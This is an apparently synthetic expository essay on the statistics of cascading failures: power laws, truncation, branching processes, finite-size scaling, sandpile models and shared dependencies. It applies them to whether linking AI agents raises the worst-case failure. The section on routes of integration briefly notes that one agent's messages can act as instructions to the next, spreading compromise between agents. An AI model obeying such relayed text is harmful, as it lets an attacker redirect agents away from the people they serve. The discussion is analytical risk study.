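# How system size limits cascading failures, and whether linking AI systems raises the limit

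## Cascades, heavy tails and the largest possible event

A cascading failure, or cascade, is a chain of failures in which each failure can cause others. The textbook case is an electricity grid, where one line trips, its load moves to neighbouring lines, and some of those overload and trip too. The failures either stop after a few lines or black out a region. Banks that lend to one another can fail similarly. The size of a cascade is the number of components that fail, or the loss that results. In many systems small cascades are common and large ones rare, but the large ones are far more frequent than they would be if cascade sizes followed a bell curve.

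AI systems now do work in banking, electricity supply, health care and logistics. Linking these systems might make the worst plausible failure bigger, or it might only make failures of familiar sizes more frequent. Financial officials already worry about the first possibility. The Financial Stability Board (2026), which the G20 created after the 2008 crisis to monitor cross-border risks, warned finance ministers in August that the most advanced AI may change the speed and scale of cyber risk. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) reports that the board's chair, Andrew Bailey, told firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies". Whether linking raises the limit on such an event depends on what kind of limit is meant, and the statistics of cascades offer several candidates.

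### Power laws

Most everyday quantities have a typical size. Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, notes that the tallest adult man on record was 4.8 times as tall as the shortest, while the largest American city has at least 150,000 times the population of the smallest town. City sizes roughly follow a power law: the frequency of a size s falls as s raised to a fixed negative power. If the smallest size is 1, the density is

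p(s) = (α − 1) s^(−α)

where α, the tail exponent, must be greater than 1. Adding up everything above s gives the chance of exceeding s, which is s^(−(α−1)). That is a power law too, with an exponent smaller by one. Authors differ over which of the two exponents they quote, so a figure of 0.5 in one paper and 1.5 in another may describe the same data. Here α always belongs to the density.

A smaller α means a heavier tail. Each time the size grows tenfold, the chance of exceeding it drops by a factor of about 3 at α = 1.5 and about 32 at α = 2.5. *Scale Invariant Avalanches* (Ramos, 2011) illustrates the difference with imaginary earthquakes, one every second, whose sizes span nine powers of ten. An earthquake in the largest tenfold size range occurs about once every three and a half years with an exponent of 2, and every nine seconds with an exponent of 1.

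Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, report that measured exponents mostly lie between 2 and 3, though Newman's own table gives 1.80 for wars and 1.83 for solar flares. Clauset and his co-authors also caution that data can be consistent with a power law but can rarely establish one. The exponent 1.5 matters for cascades because a simple branching process produces it when each failure causes, on average, exactly one more. Corral, Garcia-Millan and colleagues (2018), in *Phase transition, scaling of moments, and order-parameter distributions*, derive the same value from an exact correspondence between such processes and random walks.

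### Where the power law stops

Event sizes in a finite system cannot follow a power law indefinitely. Newman's example is a computer model of forest fires on a grid. Fire sizes closely follow a power law with an exponent of about 1.19 over most of their range, but then the curve drops because no fire can burn more trees than the grid holds. A power law cut off in this way is called a truncated power law, and it has two main forms.

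The simpler one has a sharp upper end at some size C:

p(s) = (α − 1) s^(−α) / (1 − C^(−(α−1))) for s between 1 and C, and zero above C.

The denominator only spreads the missing probability over the sizes that remain. The other form multiplies the power law by an exponential factor:

p(s) ∝ s^(−α) exp(−s/s_c)

Well below s_c the factor is close to 1 and the power law holds. Compared with the pure power law, events are 0.37 times as frequent at s_c, less than a hundredth as frequent at five times s_c, and about 1/22,000 as frequent at ten times s_c. An event of a hundred times s_c is possible but so improbable that nobody need plan for it. Newman thinks real forest fires may follow a curve of this kind.

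Cascades suggest a variation on the sharp form, which Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, list among the ways to cut off a tail. In this variation, every event that would have exceeded C stops at C instead. A cascade stops this way when nothing is left to break, so the probability of all larger events is added to that of total failure.

### Cap, cutoff, record and average

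The cap is the largest event a system can produce, such as the failure of every component. Taleb and Cirillo note that a war cannot kill more people than are alive, and an earthquake cannot release more than the available energy. Their reinsurance example is closer to the case of linked systems. Each contract has a maximum claim, but a reinsurer can hold many contracts on the same source of risk, and each contract it adds raises the most it could lose in one event.

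The cutoff is the size beyond which events become much rarer than the power law implies, like s_c in the exponential form. It can lie far below the cap. For example, a network of a million components in which failures seldom cause further failures might never lose more than a few hundred at once, so its cap of a million would be correct but useless as a guide to likely losses. The literature uses the term loosely (Ramos calls the sharp upper end itself a cut-off), which causes a good deal of confusion about "maximum" losses.

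The largest observed event depends on the number of events recorded as well as on the system. Newman shows that the largest of n draws from a power law grows roughly as n^(1/(α−1)). At α = 1.5 that is n squared, so ten times as many events make the largest about a hundred times as big, while the cap and cutoff stay the same. If incidents become more frequent, new records will therefore be set even if the largest possible event has not changed, and a short record understates how large an event the system can produce. *Estimators for the exponent and upper limit, and goodness-of-fit tests* (2009) points out that the usual estimate of an upper limit is the largest data point, which is bound to be too low. Taleb and Cirillo add that a capped and an uncapped tail are practically indistinguishable until observations come near the cap.

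Insurers and regulators usually want the average loss, but with a heavy tail it depends on the part of the distribution that nobody has observed. A power law with no upper limit has an infinite mean if α is 2 or less. Newman explains that every finite sample still has a finite average, but this average varies so widely between samples that one sample's average is no guide to the next. A cap on event size makes the mean finite, but it can still be hard to observe. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) caps the possible death toll of a war, then estimates the true average above various minimum sizes. At the lower minimums, the estimate is almost three times the average of the recorded wars.

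### What a higher cap does to the average

The dependence is easiest to see with a density proportional to s^(−1.5) between 1 and a cap C. The total weight is the integral of s^(−1.5) from 1 to C, which is 2(1 − 1/√C). The mean is the integral of s × s^(−1.5), which is 2(√C − 1), divided by that weight:

mean = (√C − 1) / (1 − 1/√C) = √C

Raising the cap from 10,000 to 1,000,000 increases the mean loss from 100 to 1,000 but hardly changes ordinary incidents.

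| | Cap 10,000 | Cap 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Median event | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Chance of exceeding 10 | 30.9% | 31.6% |
| Chance of exceeding 100 | 9.1% | 9.9% |
| Chance of exceeding 1,000 | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| Chance of exceeding 10,000 | 0 | 0.9% |
| Chance of exceeding 100,000 | 0 | 0.2% |
| Mean event | 100 | 1,000 |

In the system with the higher cap, fewer than one event in a hundred exceeds 10,000, but those events account for 90 percent of the mean. A record of 100 events from that system has about a 40 percent chance of including none that large.

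If cascades that would exceed the system's size are counted as total failures, the means roughly double, to 199 and 1,999. One event in a hundred is then a total failure in the smaller system, and one in a thousand in the larger, where the loss is a hundred times as large. The exponent matters more. With α = 2.5, the same rise in the cap moves the mean only from 2.97 to 3.00. A higher cap changes the average loss substantially only when the tail is heavy, with α below 2.

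The example also assumes that the power law continues up to the new cap. If an exponential cutoff instead sits at 10,000, with α still 1.5, the mean is about 89 whether the system has a million components or a billion. The mean rises only if the cutoff does too, reaching about 887 with a cutoff at 1,000,000. Integrating AI systems raises the cap by adding components and connections, but whether it raises the cutoff depends on how readily failures pass along the new connections.

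If four sectors of 10,000 components each were linked so thoroughly that cascades spread through them as if they were a single system, the cap would rise to 40,000 and the mean event from 100 to 200. That is a serious change, but well short of the hundredfold rise in the table, which would require a hundred such sectors or a new kind of loss from each failed component.

If failures happen ten times as often and the cap stays at 10,000, the expected annual loss rises tenfold. It also rises tenfold if the cap increases a hundredfold and failures are no more frequent. The expected annual loss can therefore be the same in an economy with many more moderate failures as in one where a failure a hundred times larger has become possible, although reserves and spare capacity that would be enough for the first economy might be useless in the second.

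Something like a rising limit has already appeared in data on thefts of personal records. Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2016) fitted a truncated power law to these thefts in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*. Their model with a fixed maximum and tail has a density exponent of 1.47, close to the example above, and a mean large breach of 3.1 million records. The data favoured a model in which the maximum grows and the tail becomes heavier over the years, and its mean for 2015 is twice as large.

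### Routes by which AI integration could matter

Failure can spread most directly between AI systems when agents, which take actions as well as answer questions, act on one another's output. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) observe that agents increasingly read one another's output, call one another as tools and negotiate for the people they represent. They write from within the Federal Reserve system, but not on its behalf. A technical compromise can spread from agent to agent, and so can persuasive text, because one agent's message may work as an instruction to the next.

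Failures can spread between agents without an attacker. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes what it calls cascading reliability failures, in which one agent produces a wrong result and the next accepts it as valid input. This is more likely when agents hand off work in ordinary language rather than a structured format, and when they lose sight of the overall task, so nobody checks the result against it. These are cascades in the strict sense, and the relevant quantity is the branching ratio, the average number of further failures that one failure directly causes.

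Agents can also fail together because they share a model. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that agents trained on overlapping data and similar models may settle on the same strategies without any collusion between the firms that run them. It focuses on finance but also gives the example of content-monitoring systems that all adopt the same mistaken view of what speech to restrict. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) accepted that agents built on the same base model may fail together, but described the empirical evidence from deployed systems as limited. A shared model can also make it easier for failures to spread from one agent to another, because an agent with the same blind spots as its neighbour is less likely to catch its neighbour's mistakes.

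Shared cloud infrastructure is the third, and the least specific to AI. Hospitals, banks and freight companies may use entirely different models and never exchange a message, but still run them in the same data centres. When a shared dependency like this fails, it affects all the systems that rely on it at once, whereas in a cascade one failure causes the next.

The distinction affects which remedies can work. Nagaraj and Lee calculate that splitting a population of agents into isolated segments confines an outbreak that starts in one of them. Isolation does not contain a fault in a model that every segment runs, and adding more agents on the same model does not dilute it.

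## What sets the limit on cascade size in theory

Whether linking AI systems raises the cutoff as well as the cap depends on how failures spread. The simplest model of this spread is the branching process, which demographers first used to study whether family lines die out. Physicists and engineers have since applied it to nuclear reactions, earthquakes and blackouts.

### The branching process

One component fails and causes a random number of further failures, which make up the first generation. Each of those causes a random number more, and the cascade stops when a generation has no failures. Garcia-Millan, Font-Clos and Corral (2014), in *Finite-size scaling of survival probability in branching processes*, assume that the number of failures each component causes is independent of the others and follows the same distribution. The mean of that distribution is the branching ratio m.

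If a cascade starts with one failure and each failure causes m more on average, generation t contains m^t failures on average. The average size of the whole cascade is 1 + m + m² + ..., which equals 1/(1 − m) when m is below 1. In this case the process is subcritical and always dies out. When m = 1 it is critical, and the average size is infinite even though every cascade still ends. When m is above 1 it is supercritical, and a cascade has some chance of continuing forever, which in a real system means until it runs short of components.

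Researchers usually use a Poisson distribution for the number of further failures each failure causes. Qi, Ju and Sun (2014), in *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages With Multi-Type Branching Processes*, justify this choice for blackouts because one outage could trigger any of a large number of others, each with a very small and nearly independent probability. With m = 0.9, 41 percent of failures cause no further failures, 37 percent cause one, 16 percent cause two, and 6 percent cause three or more.

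The chance that a cascade contains exactly s failures follows in two steps. All but the first failure have a cause inside the cascade, so the s failures together must cause exactly s − 1. The Poisson probability of this is e^(−ms) (ms)^(s−1) / (s−1)!. Most of the ways of sharing out those s − 1 failures would end the cascade early, and only one in s keeps it going to the full size. Dividing by s gives

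P(s) = e^(−ms) (ms)^(s−1) / s!

Statisticians call this the Borel distribution, and *The Impact of Connectivity on the Production and Diffusion of Knowledge* (2022) applies it to the spread of knowledge through a network. For large s, Stirling's approximation to the factorial turns it into

P(s) ≈ s^(−3/2) exp(−s/s_c) / (m√(2π)), with s_c = 1/(m − 1 − ln m)

This is a power law with α = 1.5 and an exponential cutoff at s_c. The exponent does not depend on the branching ratio m, so m affects large events almost entirely by changing s_c.

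| Branching ratio m | Average cascade | Cutoff s_c | Chance of more than 1,000 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 | practically none |
| 0.9 | 10 | 187 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 19,900 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 | infinite | none | 1 in 40 |

Close to the critical point, the cutoff is roughly 2/(1 − m)². Halving the distance between m and 1 therefore doubles the average cascade size but quadruples the cutoff. An operator who watches only the average will underestimate how fast the large cascades are growing.

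The Poisson assumption has little effect on the cutoff. *Self-Organized Branching Processes* (Zapperi, Lauritsen and Stanley), which explains how model sandpiles settle at the critical point, lets each failure cause either two more or none. Its formula gives cutoffs of 199 for m = 0.9 and 20,000 for m = 0.99, almost the same as those above. *Field-theoretic approach to the universality of branching processes* (Garcia-Millan, Pausch and colleagues, 2018) explains the similarity. Near the critical point, the mean and variance of the number of further failures each failure causes are enough to determine the statistics of cascade sizes.

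Near the critical point, the cutoff is about 2σ²/(1 − m)², where σ² is the variance in the number of failures each failure directly causes. In both examples, σ² is close to 1. If instead 99 failures in 100 cause no others and the hundredth causes 90, the branching ratio is still 0.9 and the average cascade is still 10, but the cutoff is about 16,600, compared with 187 in the Poisson case. If AI integration concentrates connections in a few heavily used systems, it can raise the cutoff substantially without changing m.

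These formulas do not include the number of components in the system. A subcritical network of a million components has the same cutoff as one of ten thousand if m is the same. In practice, m may change as a system grows, because it equals the number of components each failure can reach times the chance that each of them fails. With 20 such contacts and a 4.5 percent chance each, m is 0.9. Two more contacts of the same kind raise m to 0.99 and make the cutoff about a hundred times as large. The cutoff therefore depends much more on the number of new links per component, and how easily failures cross them, than on the number of new components.

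### How far a cascade gets

Real chains of dependence have a limited depth. An order might pass through a dozen firms, or a task through a few dozen software agents, but rarely through thousands. Garcia-Millan, Font-Clos and Corral take the largest possible number of generations, L, as the size of the system and ask how likely a cascade is to get that far. Their answer is a finite-size scaling law, a rule by which event statistics near the critical point change with system size:

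P(L) ≈ F(x) / (σ²L), where x = L(m − 1) and F(x) = 2x e^x / (e^x − 1)

The branching ratio affects a cascade's chance of crossing the system only through x, the distance from the critical point multiplied by the depth. If a system is twice as deep and half as far from the critical point, x is the same and a cascade is half as likely to cross the system. Results from simulations with Poisson, binomial and geometric distributions all fell on the same curve.

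Well below the critical point the chance of reaching generation L falls exponentially with L. At m = 1 it is 2/(σ²L), so it falls only in proportion to depth. Above the critical point it levels off at 2(m − 1)/σ², which no extra depth reduces. With σ² = 1 the law gives:

| Generations | m = 0.99 | m = 1 | m = 1.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.2% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 0.2% | 2.0% |

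In a system 100 generations deep, the three cases differ by a factor of less than three. They differ sharply only in much deeper systems, so the terms "subcritical" and "supercritical" are not very informative for a shallow system whose m is close to 1.

The law is an approximation. *Exact derivation of a finite-size-scaling law and corrections to scaling* (Corral, Garcia-Millan and Font-Clos, 2016) compares it with an exact solution for the geometric distribution, where P(L) = m^L (m − 1)/(m^(L+1) − 1). The error stays within 5 percent only if m is between 1 − √(0.1/L) and 1.05. At L = 1,000 the lower limit is 0.99, so the "one in a million" above is at the edge of the range where the law is this accurate.

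In the random-walk correspondence that Corral and colleagues used to derive the exponent 1.5, the average cascade size levels off with depth below the critical point, grows in proportion to depth at the critical point, and grows exponentially with depth above it. The average size is 1 + m + m² + ... + m^L, where m is the average number of failures each failure triggers and L is the depth. At L = 1,000, it is about 100 for m = 0.99, 1,001 for m = 1, and about 2.1 million for m = 1.01, if the system has that many components.

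### When each component fails only once

A real cascade has a finite number of components to spread through and slows down well before the last one fails, whereas a branching process never runs out of components. *Scaling Behavior of Threshold Epidemics* (Ben-Naim and Krapivsky, 2012) analyzes this slowdown for an infection that nobody catches twice, and the argument also applies to any component that fails once and stays down.

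Suppose n of N components have already failed. A fraction n/N of the attempts to spread then hit components that are already down, and the branching ratio falls from m to m(1 − n/N). A cascade that starts exactly at the critical point is therefore subcritical by the time it has grown. If M is the largest size it normally reaches, it ends up about M/N below the critical point, and the average size of a process that far below is about N/M. The power law s^(−3/2) running up to M has an average of about √M. The two estimates agree only if N/M ≈ √M, which gives

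M ≈ N^(2/3)

In a system of N = 10,000 components, the largest cascades are on the order of 460 components, under 5 percent of the system. The average cascade size grows as N^(1/3), which simulations with up to a billion components and a billion runs confirmed. Ben-Naim and Krapivsky credit the rule for the average to the mathematician Anders Martin-Löf, who published it in 1998. *Size of Outbreaks Near the Epidemic Threshold* describes outbreaks of this kind as intermediate between endemic ones, with a few cases, and pandemics, which reach a fixed share of the population.

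This changes the earlier calculation of how a higher cap affects the average loss. That calculation assumed the power law ran all the way to the cap, so the average grew as the square root of system size, and a system ten times as large had an average loss 3.2 times as high. If components fail only once, the power law stops at N^(2/3), and the same tenfold increase in size raises the average by a factor of about 2.2.

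Ben-Naim and Krapivsky find that the critical N^(2/3) law holds when the branching ratio m is within about N^(−1/3) of 1, which is roughly 0.05 for 10,000 components and 0.01 for a million. When m is below this range, the branching ratio sets the cutoff instead of the system's size. Their model lets any infected individual infect any other, and they point out that most real populations have a spatial or network structure that could change the result.

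The same law governs random networks, and the estimates for them are sharper. Join each pair of N components with probability m/N, and let one failure bring down everything connected to it. The largest possible cascade is the largest connected cluster. *The probability of unusually large components in the near-critical Erdős-Rényi graph* (2016) gives a formula for the probability that this cluster far exceeds its usual scale. At m = 1, in a very large network, the cluster exceeds three times N^(2/3) with a probability of about 0.35 percent, and four times N^(2/3) in about one in 45,000 networks. So N^(2/3) does act as a limit, although a cascade could in principle reach all N components.

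### Merging ten networks

According to *A novel approach to the giant component fluctuations* (2024), the largest cluster grows only with the logarithm of N below the critical point, while above it a single giant cluster holds a fixed share of the network. That share equals the probability that a Poisson branching process never ends. The table applies these rules to ten random networks of 10,000 components that become one network of 100,000. It assumes that m stays the same, so each component has as many links as before, but the links now reach across the combined network.

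| Branching ratio | Growth rule | Largest cascade, 10,000 components | Largest cascade, 100,000 components | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | logarithm of N | about 17 | about 24 | 1.4 times |
| 1 | N^(2/3) | order of 460 | order of 2,150 | 4.6 times |
| 1.5 | N | about 5,800 | about 58,000 | 10 times |

The small increase in the top row comes mostly from having ten times as many places where a cascade can start. The worst cascade across the ten networks would be about 24 even without merging them. Merging subcritical networks is nearly harmless as long as it doesn't change m, but merging supercritical ones multiplies the worst case by the number of networks.

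A short record may not reveal which row applies. *The Impact of Connectivity on the Production and Diffusion of Knowledge* proves that, above the critical point, the cascades that fail to take off have the same size distribution as those of a subcritical process. In a very large network with m = 1.05, about 9 percent of initial failures set off cascades that take down about 9 percent of the network. The other 91 percent have the same size distribution as cascades with m = 0.95. A record of 20 cascades has a 14 percent chance of containing none of the large ones, and anyone who estimated m from such a record would conclude that the system was safely subcritical.

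### When components can fail again

Some components can fail more than once. A server can restart and crash again, and a software agent can retry a task and get it wrong again. In such systems N no longer limits the number of failures, so something else has to end the largest cascades. *Finite-size scaling and cutoff functions of critical avalanches under cubic saturation* (Kojima, Hosoda and colleagues, 2026) examines this for bursts of activity in a model of a neural network, where each unit can fire many times.

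In this model, the growth of a burst slows as the number of active units, n, rises. If the slowdown is proportional to n²/N (quadratic saturation), the number of events in the largest bursts is proportional to N. If it is proportional to n³/N² (cubic saturation), the slowdown is weaker while n is small, and the number of events in the largest bursts grows as N^(4/3).

At the critical point, a burst that reaches n active units lasts for a time of order n, so it contains about n² events. It stops growing when the total drag over that time is about as large as n. With quadratic drag, (n²/N) × n ≈ n, so n ≈ N^(1/2) and the burst has about N events. With cubic drag, n ≈ N^(2/3) and the burst has about N^(4/3) events.

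Merging ten critical networks therefore raises the cutoff 4.6 times if each component can fail only once, 10 times with quadratic saturation, and about 22 times with cubic saturation. With cubic saturation, a cascade can contain more failures than the system has components. Kojima and his co-authors also derived the full distribution of cascade sizes for this case. It follows s^(−3/2) for small cascades, then changes smoothly to an exponential tail. Exact calculations for up to 600,000 units converged on the predicted exponents.

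The cubic case is probably rare outside the model. Kojima and colleagues show that if a unit cannot fire while it is already active, a quadratic term appears and takes effect before the cubic one. A server that is down cannot go down again until someone restarts it, so N is a more natural guess than N^(4/3) for the cutoff in most infrastructure. Both results apply only very close to m = 1. The cutoff also counts every failure, including repeated failures of the same component, which may do much less damage than the first.

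### Two coupled sectors

Merging whole networks at constant m is an artificial case, because AI integration is more likely to add some links between sectors that remain largely separate. For example, each failure in banking or freight might cause an average of 0.9 further failures in its own sector. If AI agents connect the two sectors so that each failure also causes an average of 0.09 failures in the other, the total is 0.99 in both sectors, and the coupled system behaves like a single one with m = 0.99. The average cascade grows from 10 failures to 100, of which an average of 47 are outside the sector where it started. The cutoff rises about a hundredfold, from 187 to 19,900.

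Coupling that only diverts failures, by contrast, does not make cascades larger. If each failure now causes 0.81 failures in its own sector and 0.09 in the other, the total is still 0.9, so the average stays at 10 and the cutoff at 187. About three of the ten failures now happen in the other sector. A bank diverts some of its risk when it replaces a financial supplier with a logistics firm, but it adds risk when it keeps the supplier and also lets its agents trade messages with a logistics firm's agents. Much of the disagreement over whether integration is dangerous is about which of these is more common, and the theory cannot settle that.

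The direction of the links matters too. For several kinds of failure at once, Qi and colleagues arrange the average numbers in a matrix, with one entry for each kind of cause and effect. The largest eigenvalue of the matrix then takes the place of m. For two sectors that each have 0.9 at home, it works out as

m = 0.9 + √(bc)

where b is the average number of failures that one failure in the first sector causes in the second, and c is the number in the opposite direction. If b is 0.09 and c is zero, m stays at 0.9. The average cascade that starts in the first sector still nearly doubles, from 10 to 19, but it cannot feed on itself. With b = 0.09 and a feeble return link of c = 0.001, m is only 0.909. Coupling brings a system much closer to the critical point only if failures can come back.

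Qi and colleagues applied the method to 50,000 simulated cascades on a standard 118-bus test grid. Line outages alone had a branching ratio of 0.45. Counting lost customer load as a second kind of failure raised the estimate to 0.55, and also counting disconnected parts of the grid raised it to 0.64. They conclude that studying only one kind of failure underestimates how far cascades spread. In their matrix, however, influence runs almost entirely one way. A line outage causes 0.42 units of lost load on average, while a unit of lost load causes only 0.0018 line outages. The matrix's largest eigenvalue is about 0.45, the same as for lines alone. They attribute the gap to the Poisson assumption and trust the higher figure, which comes from directly counting failures. But that count includes lost load that causes almost no further failures, so the higher estimates are weaker evidence of a real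 approach to criticality than they appear.

One-way coupling can still ruin a small sector. *The structure of infectious disease outbreaks across the animal-human interface* (2013) models an infection that is at its critical point in animals and subcritical among humans. The size of the largest human outbreak depends on both populations. When the animal population is much larger than the human population raised to the power 3/2, the predicted outbreak exceeds the number of humans, so the human population becomes the limit. A sector of ten million components at its critical point can have cascades on the order of 46,000 failures. If enough of those failures spread to a dependent sector of 10,000 components, they can make all of it fail, even though that sector would never have a large cascade by itself.

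All the figures for added coupling assume very large sectors. With 5,000 components in each sector, 10,000 in all, the coupled system's branching ratio of 0.99 lies well inside the critical window, and system size limits cascades long before they reach the cutoff of 19,900. The largest cascades are then of the order of 460, about two and a half times the old cutoff of 187 rather than a hundred times. The average is of the order of 20, not 100. The full hundredfold rise requires a few million components that can pass failures to one another. Whether AI integration could cause such a rise therefore depends partly on what counts as a component, since a few hundred large institutions could never produce it but millions of software agents might.

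Several channels can also link the same components. Nagaraj and Lee treat the spread of a technical compromise and the spread of persuasive messages between agents as two networks over the same population, and show that under certain conditions their branching ratios add. Ratios of 0.6 for exploits and 0.5 for persuasion look safe if different teams check each one, but they add up to 1.1, and an outbreak that takes off at that ratio reaches about 18 percent of a large population.

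Their segmentation result has a similar weakness. At m = 1.5, an outbreak that takes off reaches 58 percent of the agents, and splitting them into ten isolated segments cuts that to 5.8 percent. But the calculation assumes the outbreak starts in one place. An attacker who can start one in every segment would again reach 58 percent of the agents.

### Shared dependencies

A fault in something that every segment relies on can have this effect without an attacker. If 1,000 firms each have a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year, independently of one another, 10 fail in an average year, and more than 20 fail in fewer than two years out of a thousand. The probability that 300 fail in the same year is less than 1 in 10^300.

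Now suppose 300 of the firms run on one cloud provider and fail only if it does, which also has a 1 percent chance. Each firm's risk is the same as before, and the expected number of failures is still 10. In 99 years out of 100, on average, about 7 firms fail, which is slightly fewer than before, but in a year when the provider fails, about 307 do. The standard deviation of the yearly number of failures rises from 3 to 30, and a 20-year record has an 82 percent chance of containing no year in which the provider fails.

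Nothing spreads in this example, so the branching ratio is zero and the cap is 1,000 firms in both cases, but the largest event to plan for has changed. The cutoff formulas don't account for this change because they describe cascades that begin with a single failure. If failures also spread, each of the 300 firms starts its own cascade. In a large enough network, the total then averages 300/(1 − m), which is 600 failures at m = 0.5 and 3,000 at m = 0.9. The corresponding cutoffs for a single initial failure are 5 and 187. A shared dependency can therefore cause a very large event even in a system well below the critical point.

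Nagaraj and Lee prove a general version for AI agents that share a model. Each agent's loss has a private part, with average μ, and a part that strikes every agent at once: with probability p, a fault in the shared model costs each of them M. They measure risk by expected shortfall, the average loss over the worst cases, for example the worst 5 percent. Let q be that fraction. As the number of agents grows, the private losses average out, and the expected shortfall per agent settles at

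Mp/q + μ

as long as p is no larger than q. The ordinary average loss is only Mp + μ. With p = 1 percent, M = 100, μ = 1 and q = 5 percent, the average is 2 and the floor is 21. Without the shared fault, the expected shortfall would fall to 1 as agents were added. With it, the ten-thousandth agent makes the group no safer than the thousandth.

The theorem covers only the addition of agents that use the same model. Suppose instead that the agents are spread evenly over five models, each with an independent 1 percent chance of a fault. The largest likely loss falls from 100 per agent to 20. Measured over the worst 5 percent of cases, the floor remains 21, because some model now fails in 4.9 percent of periods and all of those fall within the worst 5 percent. Measured over the worst 1 percent, the expected shortfall drops from 101 to about 23. A regulator who cares about the largest event therefore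 gains a lot from variety among models, but the 5 percent measure would not show that gain.

The floor also depends on how agents respond to one another. If each agent adds to its own loss a fraction λ of the average loss of the others, every loss is multiplied by 1/(1 − λ). At λ = 0.5, the average in the example rises to 4 and the floor to 42. Nagaraj and Lee also show that a floor can arise even when every agent runs a different model with independent faults, if agents copy one another more under stress than in calm periods. All the parameter values in their monograph are illustrative, and they describe estimating real ones as the main open problem.

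## Simulations of networks joined together

Adding components to a linked system raises the cutoff only if the branching ratio is close to 1. It would be a coincidence if a power grid or payment system were that close to the critical point, unless something pushed it there. In 1987 the physicists Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld proposed a mechanism that could do this, using a simple computer model called the sandpile. Later researchers coupled two sandpiles and found that a few links between networks can make large cascades rarer in each.

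### The sandpile model

Each node of a network holds grains of sand, which stand for load. One grain at a time falls on a random node. A node topples when it has as many grains as neighbours, sending one grain to each neighbour, and some of those neighbours may topple in turn. Each moving grain has a small probability f of vanishing, which keeps the network from filling up. The next grain falls only when all toppling has stopped. The size of a cascade is the number of topplings.

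In *Paths to Self-Organized Criticality*, Dickman, Muñoz and colleagues explain why this settles at a critical point. They start with a closed system, in which the number of grains is fixed. Movement soon dies out if the grains are sparse, but continues indefinitely above a certain density. In an open system, some grains leave during toppling and none arrive, so the density falls. During quiet periods, grains arrive and none leave, so it rises. The density can therefore settle only at the value that separates the two regimes. Physicists call this self-organized criticality because nobody has to adjust the system to reach the critical point.

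That description leaves out two conditions. Dickman, Vespignani and Zapperi show in *Self-organized criticality as an absorbing-state phase transition* that sandpiles are critical only when the loading rate and the loss rate both go to zero. A node with k neighbours holds anything from 0 to k − 1 grains with roughly equal probability, so an arriving grain topples it with probability 1/k. The node then sends out k grains, which cause one new toppling on average, so the branching ratio is 1. Losing a fraction f of the grains lowers the ratio to 1 − f, as Fiagbe, de Kemmeter and Carletti (2026) derive in *Sandpile Models on complex networks*. If all nodes have similar numbers of neighbours, cascade sizes then follow the power law with exponent 1.5 up to an exponential cutoff. For a random network with three neighbours per node, the cutoff is about 350 topplings at f = 0.1 and about 40,000 at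 f = 0.01.

If every node sheds load at a fixed rate, the cutoff stays the same however large the network is. In the older version of the model, grains leave only at the edges, and a larger system has relatively less edge. Dickman and Muñoz's simulations of a one-dimensional version give a cutoff that grows as the length to the power 2.21, so a system ten times as long has a cutoff about 160 times as high. Linking self-organized systems therefore raises the cutoff only if their means of shedding load do not grow along with them.

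The result is different in networks with hubs, which Fiagbe and colleagues also study. In these networks, the number of neighbours per node follows a power law with an exponent γ between 2 and 3. Without loss, the tail exponent of cascade sizes is γ/(γ − 1), which is 1.67 for γ = 2.5. Strong loss raises it to γ, or 2.5 in this example, but produces no exponential cutoff, so the power law stops only because the network runs out of nodes. In networks of 10,000 nodes, this regime was visible only when at least 40 percent of moving grains vanished.

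Real infrastructure meets some of the conditions for self-organized criticality, since demand grows slowly, spare capacity costs money, and failures relieve the strain quickly. But Watkins, Pruessner and colleagues (2015), in *25 Years of Self-Organized Criticality*, warn against inferring it from a power law, because many other mechanisms also produce power laws. They saw no unambiguous evidence of self-organized criticality outside computer models. AI services fit the analogy even less well, because new requests and retries of failed ones keep arriving during an outage. In a sandpile, heavy loading during a cascade keeps the density above the critical value, and the toppling never quite stops.

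An operator could also remove load before it causes a cascade. *Controlling avalanche sizes in the Abelian sandpile model* (de Jongh, Járai and colleagues, 2026) works out when this is worthwhile, counting each grain removed as equivalent to a set number of topplings. On a line of L nodes, with L odd, never intervening is the best policy only if that number is at least (L + 1)²/8. This threshold is 12.5 topplings for 9 nodes and 1,250 for 99, so removing a grain is worth a hundred times as much on a line 11 times as long. Below the threshold, it is better to remove grains from the middle of the line, where they have furthest to travel, and to leave the ends alone. These results assume that the harm from a cascade is proportional to its size. If large cascades are disproportionately harmful, removal is presumably worth more.

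### Two networks that share load

Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (*Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, 2011) simulated two networks of 2,000 nodes each. Every node had three neighbours in its own network and, with probability p, one neighbour in the other network. They dropped two million grains, with f = 0.01, and recorded how often a cascade caused more than 1,000 topplings in a given network.

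The chance of a large cascade fell by about 70 percent as p rose from 0.0005 to about 0.075, which is from one link to about 150 in networks of this size. With more links, it rose again. The best value of p hardly changed when the threshold for a large cascade was set anywhere between 400 and 1,500 topplings. Adding links inside a single network did not produce this dip.

The links help by diverting load. A toppling causes on average 1 − p/4 further topplings in its own network and p/4 in the other. At p = 0.075 these averages are 0.981 and 0.019. They still sum to 1, so the coupling only moves failures from one network to the other, as in the earlier two-sector example. Most cascades are small, so load that crosses over usually comes to rest there, leaving less to spread the original cascade. With many links, diverted load returns, and the neighbour's own large cascades cross over more often.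 Each link also adds one grain of capacity to each node it joins, so the networks hold more load that a cascade can release.

The largest cascades across both networks combined grew as Brummitt and colleagues added links between them. They attributed this mainly to the added capacity. When they instead converted existing internal links into links between the networks, which left capacity unchanged, the largest joint cascades barely grew. Even with new links, the increase was modest and roughly in line with the extra load. An owner who looks only at one network would therefore build links up to p = 0.075, even though this makes the largest cascades across both networks bigger.

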